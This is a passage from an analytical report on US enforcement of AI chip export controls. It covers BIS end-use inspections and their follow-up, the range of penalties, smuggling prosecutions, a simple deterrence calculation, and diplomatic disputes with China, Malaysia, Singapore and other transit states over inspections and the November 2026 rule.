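5. If the operator fails to send them, or sends fakes, BIS asks the host government for an immediate visit and stops approving new shipments.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 sites have diverted chips. An inspector who visited sites at random would find diversion about once in 50 visits. Now suppose the first two steps flag 18 of those 20 sites, but also 98 of the other 980. An inspector who visited only flagged sites would find diversion about once in six or seven visits. If video and return requests then cleared 80 of the 98 wrongly flagged sites, but also three of the 18 with diverted chips, BIS would have 33 sites left to visit, and 15 of them would have diverted chips.

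These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones yet. BIS could measure the false alarm rate by running the system for a few months before attaching penalties. The example also leaves five guilty sites unvisited, two that raised no alarm and three that passed the later checks. BIS should therefore visit some sites at random too, including those whose chips always reply on time.

In the Super Micro case, remote location checks would also have alerted BIS months before the December visit. If new chips had been required to respond to a check within 60 days of delivery, BIS would have known by mid-July 2025 that thousands of the chips shipped in April and May had not responded. The replicas could not have responded in their place because they did not work. The buyer might plausibly have said that its servers were still in boxes, but BIS could have asked it to send in ten of the chips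 the next day.

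## Acting on what an inspection finds

Suppose BIS asks an operator in Johor to send in ten chips by the next day, and only four arrive. BIS has to decide what the shortfall means and how to respond. Its options range from adding a name to an internal list to helping prosecutors put someone in prison, and stronger measures generally need better evidence.

### The three ratings

After a visit, the inspecting officer sends the results to a specialist in the United States, who recommends a rating to a supervisor. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General describes three ratings. "Favourable" means the end user is following the licence and the export rules, and BIS takes no further action. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as servers held by another company. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because a guard refused entry.

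After either bad rating, the specialist must put the company on BIS's internal watch list. An unfavourable rating also requires a preliminary investigation, called an investigative lead, unless BIS has already opened one. The specialist has five days to submit a bad result to the supervisor and ten days to submit a favourable one.

Treating unverified checks more lightly is fair to an honest company whose confused guard turned an officer away, but it may also reward obstruction. An operator who has sold 500 servers to a buyer in Shenzhen would rather turn an officer away at the gate than let the officer find the empty racks. BIS could reduce this incentive by scheduling a second visit and imposing tougher measures if the operator refuses again.

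### From a watch list to prison

The table sets out the main measures, roughly from mildest to most severe. A company can face several of them at once.

| Measure | Test | Effect | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch list | An unfavourable or unverified check | BIS looks more closely at future licence applications | No formal appeal, because the list is internal |
| Unverified List | BIS cannot confirm through a check that the company is a genuine and reliable end user | Sellers lose the use of licence exceptions, and need a signed statement from the company even for goods that require no licence | The company can supply information and complete a check |
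| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company acts against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so | Sellers need a licence, which BIS usually refuses | A written request to the committee that controls the list |
| Denial order | For a temporary order, the need to prevent an imminent violation; for a longer one, a violation or a conviction | The company may not take part in trade in goods under US export rules, and others may not supply it | For a temporary order, an administrative judge makes a recommendation and the head of BIS decides |
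| Civil penalty | A violation, usually without proof of intent | Up to $374,474 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation | A hearing before an administrative judge, then review by the head of BIS |
| Prosecution | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of a wilful violation | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation | Trial and the ordinary criminal appeals |

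BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the company, which is useful when a shipment is about to leave. Each order can last up to 180 days and can be renewed. After a criminal conviction, BIS can deny someone export privileges for up to ten years.

Getting off the Entity List is much harder than getting onto it. The committee that controls the list has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. A majority can add a company, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. The company has no further appeal within the Commerce Department, and Congress exempted most BIS decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. Officials need to act quickly when servers are about to disappear, but an innocent company could wait years to get off the list.

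The October 2022 policy on blocked checks goes further, because it lets BIS punish a company for what its government does. If a government blocks a check, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List after 60 days and on the Entity List after 120. BIS changed its listing criteria at the same time, so that a government's sustained lack of cooperation could itself justify an Entity listing. That December, it moved nine Russian companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List and removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing checks on them.

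This pressure works by giving companies a reason to lobby their own ministries to allow a visit. It is hard on an operator that is willing to be inspected, but sparing that operator would give governments a simple way to protect smugglers. A reasonable compromise would be for BIS to remove the company automatically once a check finds nothing wrong.

BIS also imposes civil penalties on established companies. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a July 2025 settlement with a large American supplier of chip-design software that had illegally exported its technology to a company on the Entity List. The supplier accepted a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures. In January 2026 a European company paid $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking goods to a listed factory within China. Neither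 case involved AI chips, but the second shows that a transfer within a foreign country can lead to an American penalty.

### The audit of June 2026

A check can lead to these measures only if someone completes it. On 23 June 2026 the inspector general published an audit of 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. American companies made about 9.35 million exports there over those years, so BIS selected about one in 14,600 for a check. These figures cover exports of every kind, and the audit does not give a separate figure for AI chips.

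Of the 642 checks, 99 (15%) were still open in BIS's computer system months or years later. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which involved goods worth $1.75 million in total, about the price of seven AI servers. The inspector general removed the descriptions of the goods from the public version at BIS's request, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the missed checks were.

The other 76 checks had missed their closing deadlines. Half had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. In most of these cases an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to the supervisor. In 13 cases BIS had therefore failed to put companies with bad results on the watch list, and in five it had not opened the required investigative lead. The companies could keep applying for licences without the extra scrutiny that should have followed a bad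 result.

The auditors blamed weak management. BIS had no routine for following a check from approval to closure, and its computer system could not flag overdue checks, so supervisors had to open each record by hand. Senior officials learned of the backlog only because of the audit. Yet one clerk could have tracked the checks in a spreadsheet, since 642 in five years is about two and a half a week.

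BIS agreed to introduce regular monitoring and to report overdue checks and unfinished follow-up to the assistant secretary for enforcement. It also added the missing companies to the watch list, opened leads, or did both. But it rejected the finding that it had not taken adequate action, because end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. Its objection to the wording is fair, but doesn't excuse losing track of the checks.

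BIS also promised to fix "the last administration's weaknesses". The audited period ran from October 2019 to September 2024, so it included almost 16 months of Donald Trump's first term as well as most of Joe Biden's. A backlog that built up under both is more likely to come from the agency's procedures than from one administration's priorities. The backlog also weakens the 2022 policy, because BIS can count 60 days from a request only if someone notices that the check has not happened.

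### Who is liable after a resale

Suppose BIS does follow up, and finds that five servers sold to a reseller in Johor are now in Shenzhen. The reseller broke American law if it sent them there without a licence, but the California company that sold them to the reseller may have done nothing wrong.

A company that ships AI chips to China without the required licence commits a civil violation even if it made an honest mistake. If someone else later diverts the chips, the seller's liability usually depends on what it knew. The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer this awareness from deliberate ignorance, which Avellar and Grunewald call "self-blinding". For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

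In practice, the standard depends on warning signs. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists several from the case against ALX Solutions, a small California company that prosecutors accuse of sending AI chips to China. Its customers had no apparent history of using such chips and no equipment to run them. Its papers named freight forwarders as the final users, and payment came from companies the papers did not mention.

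If the Johor reseller's order showed the same signs, the seller would have to ask about them before shipping. A lease and an electricity contract for a real data centre might resolve the doubts. If the reseller couldn't explain why a company in Shenzhen was paying, the seller should cancel the order or take the matter to BIS. A salesperson who told the reseller to pay from a different account, and asked nothing more, would worsen the company's legal position.

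The duty continues after delivery, because American rules also prohibit financing, transporting, storing or servicing goods while knowing that a violation has occurred. If a customer in Shenzhen asked the server builder to repair one of the five servers, and the serial number showed that the builder had sold it for use in Johor, the builder could break the law by sending a spare part. Repair staff who compare serial numbers with the original sales records could catch some diversion that inspectors have not found.

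The standard leaves a gap, however. A careful reseller can show the seller a genuine lease, pay from a Malaysian bank and wait a few months before moving the servers, and neither Nvidia nor the server builder would have had any warning. Making them liable for every diversion, even without warning, would give them a strong reason to inspect, but they might also stop selling to small buyers in Southeast Asia, most of whom may be honest. The November 2026 rule changes this somewhat, because a seller that ships to a Malaysian-owned buyer without a licence now commits a violation whether or not anyone diverts the chips.

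### The American prosecutions

EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five federal prosecutions over AI chips by 1 December 2026. In the Super Micro case, Liaw is now due in court on 3 May 2027. The table covers the other main cases.

| Case | Allegation | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Two people exported advanced chips from October 2022 to July 2025 | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Prosecutors announced charges in August 2025 |
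| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Four people used a supposed property company to export 400 A100s, and tried to export 50 H200s | Malaysia and Thailand | Prosecutors announced charges in November 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | A network exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | US warehouses, then China and Hong Kong, under false labels | Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong pleaded not guilty, and the judge postponed their trial in June 2026 |
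| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Greg Lui smuggled more than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Federal agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026 |

The ALX case has the clearest known connection to an inspection. The company failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, though it isn't clear whether this started the investigation or came after it. Its owners had set it up only 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips, which is a warning sign. The Department of Justice charged both defendants, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, with a felony that carries up to 20 years in prison.

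The Tampa company would probably have failed a close check of its business, because prosecutors say it had never completed a property deal. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, reports that it received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China and that agents stopped the 50 H200s before they left.

#### The $300 million case

In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Department of Justice announced charges against Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles. He was charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to launder money, and smuggling. An FBI official said that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government.

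Prosecutors allege that Lui told manufacturers the servers were for users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had forwarders send them on to China. The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed Kuala Lumpur as their destination. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

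At about $281,000 each, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips. Exports to Malaysia needed no licence at the time, so a customs officer in Los Angeles could have opened every crate and found exactly what the papers described. The email means that someone in the Malaysian government may have had evidence of the diversion soon after it happened. Nobody has said publicly what the official did with that evidence. The shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, and the arrest came about two years later.

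#### Operation Gatekeeper

In the Houston case, Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They received more than $50 million from China, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and his company a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Prosecutors say the network used buyers who pretended the chips were for customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. In *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Department of Justice also accuses Yuan of discussing false information to give American officials about the real customer.

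Trump complicated the case within hours of its announcement in December 2025 by saying he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. One defendant's lawyers argued that the president's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House communications and indicated that he might dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that he withdrew the demand on 15 June in the same order that delayed the trial.

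The prosecutors' answer seems legally right. The chips needed a licence when the alleged exports took place, and a later announcement doesn't make an earlier export legal. But jurors may doubt that a sale gravely threatened national security when the president has since approved such sales to other buyers. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was sending "mixed messages about the importance of these export controls".

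A judge in one of the five cases has also excluded key evidence, according to EconoTimes, which did not name the case or give the reason. The effect on the prosecution is unclear. American courts can exclude evidence for several reasons, including an unlawful search or doubts about where a document came from. An officer who inspects a data centre should record who allowed the visit, who handled each server and how each photograph reached BIS, because a judge may ask about these details two years later.

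### The investigation of Apex Logistics

So far, prosecutors have mostly charged the people who bought and sold the chips. According to Business Standard, BIS is investigating Apex Logistics, a Singapore-based freight forwarder owned by the Swiss shipping group Kuehne+Nagel. The investigation could lead to the first American action against a transport company over chip smuggling.

The investigation concerns 47 shipments in 2024. People familiar with it said that two Apex employees had given each shipment a code for hardware not under US export controls. Investigators suspect that Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips went from Taiwan to the United States, then to another Asian country and on to Hong Kong, and that drivers then took them into mainland China. The investigators are concentrating on the flights from the United States to Southeast Asia.

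Apex said that the American concern involved "a small number of shipments" that may have ended up in prohibited places, and that it was cooperating fully and "committed to complete compliance". Kuehne+Nagel said that the authorities had not contacted it directly. A person familiar with Apex's response said the company doesn't know how many restricted servers were in the shipments, because it relied on codes supplied by its customers and the two employees. Both employees left soon after Apex learned of the investigation, and Apex has since tightened its procedures.

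Nobody has said how many servers BIS suspects were involved. Individual shipments in other cases held 50 to 60 servers. If all 47 shipments were that large, they would have contained 2,350 to 2,820 servers, worth more than $500 million, but the true number could be far smaller.

Forwarders normally rely on customers' codes because they can't identify the chips in every crate. What the two employees knew matters more, because American law often attributes to a company what its employees know and do as part of their jobs. Apex could therefore be liable even if its managers suspected nothing. A forwarder could reduce this risk by having a second employee approve the code for any heavy electronic shipment going to a known transit country. Because forwarders handle many customers' crates, a small change in their procedures might prevent more smuggling than another prosecution of a shell company.

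### Whether the penalties deter

A smuggler who thinks only about money will compare the profit with the likely cost of getting caught. Suppose he buys ten servers for $2.5 million and sells them in China for $3 million, a markup of 20%. If the authorities catch him, he loses the servers and pays whatever penalty follows. Smuggling stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught reaches:

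break-even chance = profit ÷ (profit + cost of servers + penalty)

If the only penalty is losing the servers, this is $0.5 million ÷ $3 million, or about 17%. The table adds a civil penalty of twice the sale price, then five years in prison, on the assumption that the smuggler would pay $1 million a year to avoid prison. It also includes a 50% markup because the real markup is uncertain.

| What the smuggler loses if caught | Break-even chance at a 20% markup | Break-even chance at a 50% markup |
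|---|---|---|
| The servers | 17% | 33% |
| The servers and a civil penalty | 5.6% | 11% |
| The servers, a civil penalty and five years in prison | 3.6% | 7.7% |

The chance of getting caught is unknown, but the court cases allow a rough guess. Dennis's total for four cases, including Super Micro, is about $974 million. At $30,000 a chip, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100s through 2025 would be worth about $20 billion, and its lowest estimate about $8.7 billion. Prosecutors have therefore identified roughly 5% to 11% of the trade. This comparison is loose because Epoch AI measured computing power instead of counting chips, some of the alleged exports never left the United States, and Dennis's total mixes the value of hardware with payments. Most of the allegations are also unproven.

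If 5% is about right, the full set of penalties should deter someone who lives in the United States, has money to lose and expects a 20% markup, but not if the markup is 50%. The penalties are a much weaker deterrent for a broker who stays in Taiwan or mainland China, such as the fugitive in the Super Micro case, because he may never pay a fine or stand trial. His main risk is losing the servers, and 5% is far below even the 17% needed to deter him.

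The calculation also assumes that the authorities catch the smuggler while he still has the servers. Lui allegedly completed his sales about two years before his arrest. Prosecutors can try to recover the proceeds, but someone who expects to be paid now and caught much later, if at all, will worry less about the penalty.

Repeated smuggling is riskier. Sending all $300 million in orders the size of Lui's 27-server one would have taken about 39 orders. If each had a 3% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance of getting through all 39 would be 30%. This may explain why large smugglers eventually appear in court, unlike people who sell one crate and close the company.

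Adding years to the maximum sentence would achieve little, because twenty years is already a severe threat to anyone the United States can arrest, and a longer sentence wouldn't deter people beyond its reach. Seizing more servers in transit would affect both groups, since both would lose the money they had invested. Legal sales might also help by lowering the price smugglers can charge for the same chips, although that would partly defeat the purpose of the export control.

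Large companies probably respond to much smaller threats. Kuehne+Nagel's shares fell by as much as 4.2% on the news about Apex, although nobody had charged either company. An Entity listing would hurt Megaspeed much more than it would hurt a shell company, because Megaspeed has billions of dollars of hardware to maintain and a shell company could reopen under another name. BIS can therefore expect warnings and listings to change how established distributors, forwarders and cloud companies behave, but it needs seizures and arrests to deal with people who have no reputation to protect.

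### BIS's budget and its task

According to Morrison Foerster, Congress raised BIS's budget for the 2026 fiscal year by 23% and reserved several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement. If this increase is the $44 million that is paying for more overseas officers, BIS's budget rose from about $191 million to about $235 million. The administration's request of $450 million for 2027 would nearly double it.

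The servers in the Lui case alone were allegedly worth more than BIS's 2026 budget. That budget also has to pay for licensing and for policing every other kind of controlled export, and the November 2026 rule added licence applications from five more countries. But Homeland Security and the FBI also investigated the Houston case, so BIS's budget doesn't include all federal spending on catching chip smugglers.

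More officers would be a fairly cheap improvement. BIS logged about 1,500 end-use checks a year in 2022 and 2023. If the 11 export control officers it later reported having abroad had made all of them, each would have made about 136 a year, or nearly three a week. Another 11 officers, at an assumed $1 million each for pay, housing, security and travel, would cost $11 million a year. That is less than 5% of the 2026 budget and about the value of the hardware they would protect by stopping one diverted shipment of about 50 servers.

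But doubling the visits would also double the results to rate, and the audit found that BIS already had trouble with the results it was getting. BIS should hire enough specialists to handle the extra reports before it sends the new officers abroad, and give them a system that alerts a supervisor if a bad result is still unrated on the sixth day. The auditors found that BIS had no plans to add such warnings to its current system because it intends to overhaul its technology, so someone will have to track unrated results by hand until then.

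## Disputes between governments over inspections

A location check on a chip may reassure the exporting government but alarm the importing one, which sees a foreign device reporting from inside its data centres. China and the United States have argued about these checks since July 2025. The United States has also disagreed with Singapore, Malaysia and other countries on the route to China about how much of the checking they should do for it.

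### The H20 and hidden controls

Nvidia made the H20 chip slow enough to sell in China under the US limits of 2023. The Trump administration blocked those sales in April 2025, then said in mid-July that it would license them again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security problems. It told the company to explain whether the H20 contained vulnerabilities or backdoors, and to hand over supporting documents.

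The regulator based much of its case on American statements. The CAC pointed out that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. In May, Congressman Bill Foster had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. He was trying to show that a law on location checks would be practical, but an official in Beijing could read this as a warning that chips on sale in China could already report their locations to the United States.

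Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and published a longer defence the following week. It warned that hackers could exploit a backdoor and cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers soon found flaws in the device. Nvidia also distinguished hidden controls from phone-finding software, which the owner can choose to use. These are good reasons for Nvidia not to put a backdoor in a chip, but they don't show that the H20 lacked one.

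The CAC published no technical evidence for its suspicion either. Engineers could have tested part of it by running H20s in a closed room and recording everything they sent. A chip's messages pass through the server and the building's network, where the operator can block them, and a shutdown command from abroad could not reach a server with no outside connection. But a chip that sent nothing during the test might still contain a function that a particular signal would activate, and nobody can check billions of transistors one by one. Tests could have made a backdoor look less likely, but Nvidia could not have disproved the accusation completely.

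China's suspicion also had a precedent. In 2014 journalists published leaked documents describing how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and added surveillance devices. Two weeks after the H20 summons, Reuters published its report on the trackers hidden in some AI chip shipments. The trackers were not in the chips themselves, but the report would not have eased the CAC's concerns.

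Chinese officials may have had other reasons to object. In July, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October, even though the United States had resumed licensing the chip in August. The dispute faded without a settlement because hardly anyone in China was still buying the H20.

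### Inspections at Chinese ports

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that China had sent teams of customs officers to its major ports to look for Nvidia chips. At first they checked whether Chinese companies had stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, both of which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. They later widened the search to all advanced AI chips, including models that smugglers brought in against American law. Customs had previously let many of these through as long as the importer paid the duty.

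Chinese officers were therefore looking for some of the same crates as BIS. Stopping a smuggled server in Shenzhen keeps it from its buyer just as stopping it in Kuala Lumpur would, so the inspections probably helped enforce American export controls. But China rejects those controls, so it had little reason to send BIS the serial numbers that would have shown which reseller the smugglers got the server from.

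### The H200 in 2026

When BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told agents the chip was not permitted to enter the country. By the end of the month, Reuters was reporting conditional approvals for a few large companies. Washington had licensed more Chinese buyers by July, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible that month.

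In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. If ByteDance put 100,000 H200s in a data centre in Johor, the chips would have about 130 times the computing power at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence. Keeping the chips out of China could therefore lead companies to use the kind of arrangement that Washington now wants to restrict.

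By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. At $30,000 a chip, the stockpile would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the $2.4 billion of licensed sales Nvidia reported in China for the quarter ending 25 October. Some of the chips may still have belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, which could explain the gap, or the estimate may be too high.

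The United States was by then more willing to let H200s into China than China was. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Chinese approvals might total fewer than 200,000, according to a July report by The Information cited by CNA. Chinese officials reportedly told companies to train models on H200s and to prefer domestic processors for inference (running finished models).

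Industrial policy explains that preference better than security does. Security could justify part of it, because a remote shutdown would do more harm to a service with millions of users than to a training run. But the H200 is useful for training because it has some capabilities that Chinese alternatives have yet to match, so companies can buy enough H200s to stay competitive while Chinese chipmakers keep much of the remaining market. An import inspection helps the government enforce that division of the market whether or not the chips contain a backdoor.

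American checks can also raise revenue. H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that they face a 25% tariff on entering the United States. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion in sales, it would raise $600 million. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to doubt that the American procedure is only about security.

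The delay in Hong Kong also makes American inspections harder. Chips cannot respond to a location check while they are boxed. The US–China arrangement also requires BIS to visit within 180 days of shipment. If that period includes time in a warehouse, the deadline could pass before the buyer installs the chips. An officer could count the boxes in Hong Kong, but that would not show how the buyer later used the chips.

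Scarcity also makes smuggling more profitable. One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A smuggler who could buy one elsewhere for $300,000, and who risked only losing the server, would profit on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 67%. At a 20% markup, that threshold would be 17%. Three people said that small quantities of H200s had already entered through intermediaries and indirect routes. Some of the buyers may have been avoiding Chinese controls on chips that the United States would have allowed them to buy.

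On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and related chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Hong Kong stockpile would be enough to explain a pause, though the company was also under pressure over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. On 23 November Nvidia reinstated Huang, who had been the most vocal advocate of sales to China, as chief executive. His return makes a resumption more plausible, but Chinese customs would still have to admit the chips.

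China also objected to the November 2026 rule on remote access. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion, according to International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that he also accused Washington of repeatedly stretching the definition of national security. China's commerce ministry urged consultation but indicated it might retaliate. Neither government has withdrawn its main restrictions, so the dispute over the H200 remains unresolved.

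### American pressure in 2025

The dispute with the transit states began with a US request to Malaysia. In March 2025, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said Washington wanted his country to monitor every Nvidia shipment. It wanted servers to reach the right data centres "and not suddenly move to another ship", he said in an interview quoted by the Taipei Times. According to Fortune, he formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten data centre rules.

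The United States also had leverage over Malaysia through tariffs. In July it sent Malaysia a letter setting out a 25% tariff on Malaysian exports and a higher one on other countries' goods routed through Malaysia to avoid duties. Malaysia announced its permit rule for AI chips the same month. Wong cites an analyst at TA Securities who thought the trade ministry was trying to keep Malaysia from becoming a target of US chip controls.

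The permit rule settled the dispute for about 16 months. Malaysia would use its own law to check chips leaving the country, though it still did not meet Washington's request to monitor every arrival. In November 2026 the United States named Malaysia a high-risk destination, even though Malaysian customs had seized 102 servers that year. Other governments may notice that cooperation did not keep Malaysia off the list, and may even worry that a large seizure will count against them because it shows that smugglers use their airports.

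Singapore answered similar suspicions in February 2025, when its second trade minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but did not condone companies that used their ties to Singapore to evade them. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US* reports that he also explained the sales figures that had attracted attention. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but goods physically delivered there accounted for less than 1%, and most of those went to large companies and the Singapore government.

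The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments* traces the 22% to the third quarter of 2024. Some press reports in November 2026, such as one by HeadTopics, gave 1% as the share of the chips used in Singapore, which is a slightly different measure. The gap is weak evidence of smuggling, but the figures don't show where the rest of the goods went. Nvidia could help clarify this by publishing its revenue by delivery country.

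In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said many of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore were either "transshipped through Singapore, or moved directly to other countries", according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. Singapore customs can open a crate that changes aircraft at Changi Airport, but not one that flies from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur and is only invoiced through Singapore.

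### The threat in the November rule

The November 2026 rule put more pressure on governments as well as companies. The Commerce Department said it would monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider restricting imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable. It could also put foreign companies and individuals on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) also reports threats to limit exports of other semiconductors and to lower the country's classification in the US export control system. A lower classification could require American suppliers to apply for licences for many other goods.

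The United States justifies these measures by saying that companies have been using the five countries to get around existing controls. In the rule's text, quoted in Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026), the department says it included them because of concerns about unauthorised diversion, and adds that China could use computing power abroad to train models for military and intelligence work. In October, the Institute for Progress forecast that Southeast Asia would soon hold about three-quarters of the AI computing power that China uses abroad, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. The forecast supports singling out the region, though renting chips there was generally lawful before the rule.

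### How the five countries replied

Singapore maintained its 2025 position. "We are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries," Wong said, but the government could help the United States check companies in Singapore. It had done so in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Wong said the authorities knew exactly how data centres in Singapore were using the chips.

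Singapore had its own complaint about US cooperation. Its police began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and realised only around June that BIS was also interested in the company. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said Singapore then asked the United States for help with Megaspeed's declarations about server movements, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Wong later said that "not all of it was forthcoming". Teo acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons to withhold information. Even so, Washington's complaint about poor cooperation is weaker if it does not answer the requests it receives.

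Malaysia accepted the rule more readily. Johari Abdul Ghani, who is now trade minister, said anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules. But he said he had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse". He argued in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* that the United States should vet buyers too and tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring chips in. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the trade ministry arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to host or serve them, according to The Straits Times. Malaysia also said that only two of the three companies listed as Malaysian on the blacklist were Malaysian.

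Thailand seems to have expected less trouble. Shortly before the rule, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul said American policy was unlikely to affect the country, according to 聯合新聞網's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口*. 聯合新聞網's *美國收緊AI晶片出口管制* reported that after the announcement, the central bank said the rule required extra documents and was not a complete ban. Then Nvidia stopped server shipments. Vice commerce minister Kirida Bhaopichitr promised to scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and act against any that re-export them, but warned that new projects without American approval might never be finished.

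Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called the country nonaligned and a friend of the United States. She said it used the chips in accordance with international law, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). She may well be right, but the American complaint is about US export rules, which a sale can break without breaking international law. By 27 November she had set out three steps: a common position among ministries, stronger enforcement, and talks with Washington. JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) says she also asked data centres to find out who their customers were and what they used the computing power for.

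Indonesian authorities have given conflicting accounts of a search requested by the FBI. A senior official said police had searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks but no AI chips. The police confirmed the request but said they had not yet carried out any search, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026). The reported absence of chips is a useful lead only if the search took place. The two governments could settle the question with a signed inspection record giving the date, the address and what the officers found.

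Of the five, only Brazil was reported to be considering a challenge to the rule. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* cites people close to the government who said that it had not ruled out negotiating or contesting the rule, but that the issue had caused no great concern. They also recognised that American control over the chips' supply gave Washington considerable influence. The government set up a task force to measure the rule's effects.

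### Sovereignty and unequal treatment

The five governments can decide which officials enter their data centres, but they cannot make an American company sell them chips. The United States can therefore make inspections a condition of sale, even where it has no right to demand them. Antonelli, director of the Brazilian institute Atlantos, accepts that no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries, but she argues in *Entre Washington e Pequim* (Antonelli, 2026) that the rule makes Brazil's choices about its own infrastructure depend on a foreign power. Both points seem right, and Brazil's dependence comes largely from relying on one country's chips.

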